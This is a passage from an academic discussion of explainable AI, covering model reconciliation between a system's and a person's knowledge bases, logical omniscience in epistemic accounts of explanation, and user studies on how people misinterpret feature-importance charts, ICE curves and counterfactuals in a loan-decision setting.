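Model reconciliation comes from planning, where a system may have to explain why its plan is the best one to someone who understands the task differently. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, extend the idea to logic in general. The system and the person each have a knowledge base, which is a set of formulas, and the system's entails a decision that the person's does not. An explanation is a smallest set of formulas from the system's base that, when added to the person's base, makes it entail the decision.

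Vasileiou and colleagues find it using a hitting-set duality like the one between abductive and contrastive explanations. The duality relates minimal contradictory sets of formulas to the minimal sets whose removal restores consistency, but here the formulas come from two bases.

The new formulas may contradict what the person believes. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020) therefore defines an update that also removes formulas from the person's base until it is consistent. In the loan example, the two bases could be:

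| | Bank | Applicant 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | x1, ¬x2, ¬x3, ¬x4 | x1, ¬x2, ¬x3, ¬x4 |
| Rules | accept → x1; accept → (x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4); x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4) → accept | x1 → accept |

The applicant's base leaves out the refusal, because a base that included it would already entail the decision, leaving nothing to explain. Halpern and Pearl's original definition instead requires that the person already accept the refusal as a fact.

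Adding the formula accept → (x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4), which means that the bank accepts only people with savings, a guarantor or long employment, is enough to entail the refusal from the applicant's facts. But x1 and the old rule, x1 → accept, still entail acceptance, so one of them must be removed. Removing x1 amounts to persuading the applicant that they have no proof of income. Removing either one leaves a consistent base that entails the refusal.

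The size of the change therefore doesn't show whether a retraction is correct or absurd, but a comparison with the bank's base does, because that base includes x1 and contradicts the old rule. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) makes the retraction part of the explanation, which becomes a pair ⟨ε⁺, ε⁻⟩, where ε⁻ lists what is false in the person's base, at least by comparison with the system's. For applicant 1000, the bank adds "you also need another asset" (ε⁺) and retracts "proof of income is enough" (ε⁻).

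Which addition is smallest also depends on how the bank writes its rules. With three separate rules, the applicant learns that something more is necessary but not that savings would be enough. If the bank wrote them all as one formula, the addition would still be a single formula, but the applicant would learn the whole rule. If the base listed decisions case by case, "the bank refuses 1000" would be just as small and would explain nothing.

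A system usually can't be sure what a person believes, so the 2024 paper represents the person by a probability distribution over possible beliefs. Suppose the bank thinks there is an 80% chance that the applicant believes the old rule. If it states only the new requirement, there is an 80% chance of leaving the applicant with contradictory beliefs. If it also retracts the old rule, the explanation works whether or not the applicant believed that rule, but it includes an unnecessary sentence for applicants who never did.

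This version assumes that the system and the person share a vocabulary and that the system has the person's possible beliefs in advance. Vasileiou's (2025) dissertation, *Explainable Decision-Making*, extends the framework with explanations adapted to a person's vocabulary and with dialogues in which the system and the person exchange arguments. It reports several studies in which human participants understood the explanations well and were highly satisfied.

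### People who know every consequence

If φ and φ → ψ are true in every world a person considers possible, then so is ψ. In standard epistemic logic, the person therefore knows every consequence of what they know, as well as every logical truth. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

Assuming logical omniscience seriously distorts an account of explanations, which are useful largely because people can't work out everything that follows from what they know. If a bank published all the weights of its neural network, a logically omniscient applicant would immediately know every abductive explanation of their rejection, although a solver can fail to compute even one.

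Halpern and Pearl's account makes this assumption, because it defines knowing something as that thing being true in every context the person considers possible. Liu and Lorini's subjective explanations make it too. Model reconciliation has a similar problem, because it stops as soon as the person's base entails the decision, even if the derivation is too long for anyone to follow.

Luo and colleagues partly avoid assuming that people know every consequence of what they know. In their logic, someone can have justifications for F and for F → G without having one for G, and the paper gives this as the reason people need explanations. But a person's knowledge still includes all its consequences, so a listener who understands an explanation already knew its claim before hearing it and gains only a justification.

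Other logics also avoid assuming that people know every consequence of what they know. Awareness logics count a consequence as explicitly known only if the person is also aware of it. Logics with impossible worlds allow worlds where the premises of a valid argument are true and its conclusion is false, so someone can know the premises without knowing the conclusion. Resource-bounded logics, such as the one in chapter 5 of Termine's dissertation, limit the resources available for reasoning, whereas Ex-PCTL sets no such limit for its users.

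Suppose applicants know the target's rule but are limited to considering one feature change at a time. Applicant 1000 will find that savings would have been enough. Applicant 0000 will find no change that works, because they need both proof of income and another asset. An explanation would therefore help applicant 0000 but not applicant 1000, even though both know the rule.

### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't support

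All these remedies keep a person from drawing too many correct conclusions, but people also draw conclusions that don't follow. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 participants in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for a decision tree and a logistic regression that predicted the risk of a disease. Both models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

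For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation settled one statement and left the other open. On the statements that the explanation settled, accuracy was 85% for a plot of how two features affect the prediction, 68% for a chart of feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals (the smallest change that alters the prediction) and 50% for the model itself.

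On the second kind, participants scored highest with counterfactuals, at 39%, when guessing would give 33%. They did significantly worse with the plot and the importance chart, which they had understood best. Each explanation had only one open statement, so some of these differences may come from the wording of the statements. But for both models combined, participants did worse on the open statements for all four kinds of explanation.

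On the open statements, participants who answered incorrectly were more confident than those who answered correctly. The difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how such mistakes arise by interviewing nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some of the explanations were ICE curves, which show how an applicant's score would change as one feature varies. These curves don't show how much each feature contributed to the present score, but all nine participants used them to rank the features by importance. One reasoned that the feature with the steepest curve must have mattered most. Seven made a similar mistake with counterfactuals, assuming that the features that needed to change were the most important.

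These participants were reasoning from an assumption of their own, such as "steeper means more important", and their conclusion follows from it. A logic can therefore represent this kind of mistake by giving the person a false premise, without changing its rules of inference. Model reconciliation can do this, and it can also retract the premise. The logic of Luo and colleagues can't treat a false premise as a belief, because its agents can believe only what is true.

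The same study gives some evidence that adding information is not enough to correct a misinterpretation. Participants who saw all three explanations side by side had the correct information, but they often kept their first interpretation and sometimes took the other explanations as confirming it. A chatbot that answered questions with a more suitable explanation didn't reliably correct them either.

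An online experiment with 316 participants then compared three conditions. One group saw only the explanation. A second could also question a chatbot, which told them when and why the explanation couldn't answer their question. For the third group, the chatbot also supplied another explanation that could. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. Six of the questions had the correct answer "cannot tell from this explanation", and participants got this share of them right:

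| Condition | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| With a chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| With a chatbot that also adds an explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The third group also did better than the first on the questions that the explanation did answer, by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of explanation, so the improvement can't be due only to the chatbot teaching people to answer "cannot tell" more often.

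In model reconciliation terms, the second group got a retraction, and the third got both a retraction and an addition, which worked best. This result is encouraging for an account that includes both, although nobody in the experiment used the logic. No group got only the addition, so the evidence that additions alone fail comes from nine interviews.

Neither study tested surrogate rules. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) lists what common kinds of explanation leave unspecified, which for surrogate rules and trees includes fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the model. Someone who reads "accept if x1" can't tell from it how often the rule is wrong. The explanation supports the conclusion "everyone with proof of income gets the loan" only if the bank presents the rule as the actual one rather than an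 approximation, in which case any error is the bank's fault.

The results on confidence are a problem for any system that learns what people believe by asking them. Luo and colleagues assume that the listener's feedback is truthful, and their explainer stops when every mark is 1. But an applicant who has misread an explanation may sincerely say they understand it. A bank would learn more by asking the applicant whether everyone with proof of income gets a loan, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer.
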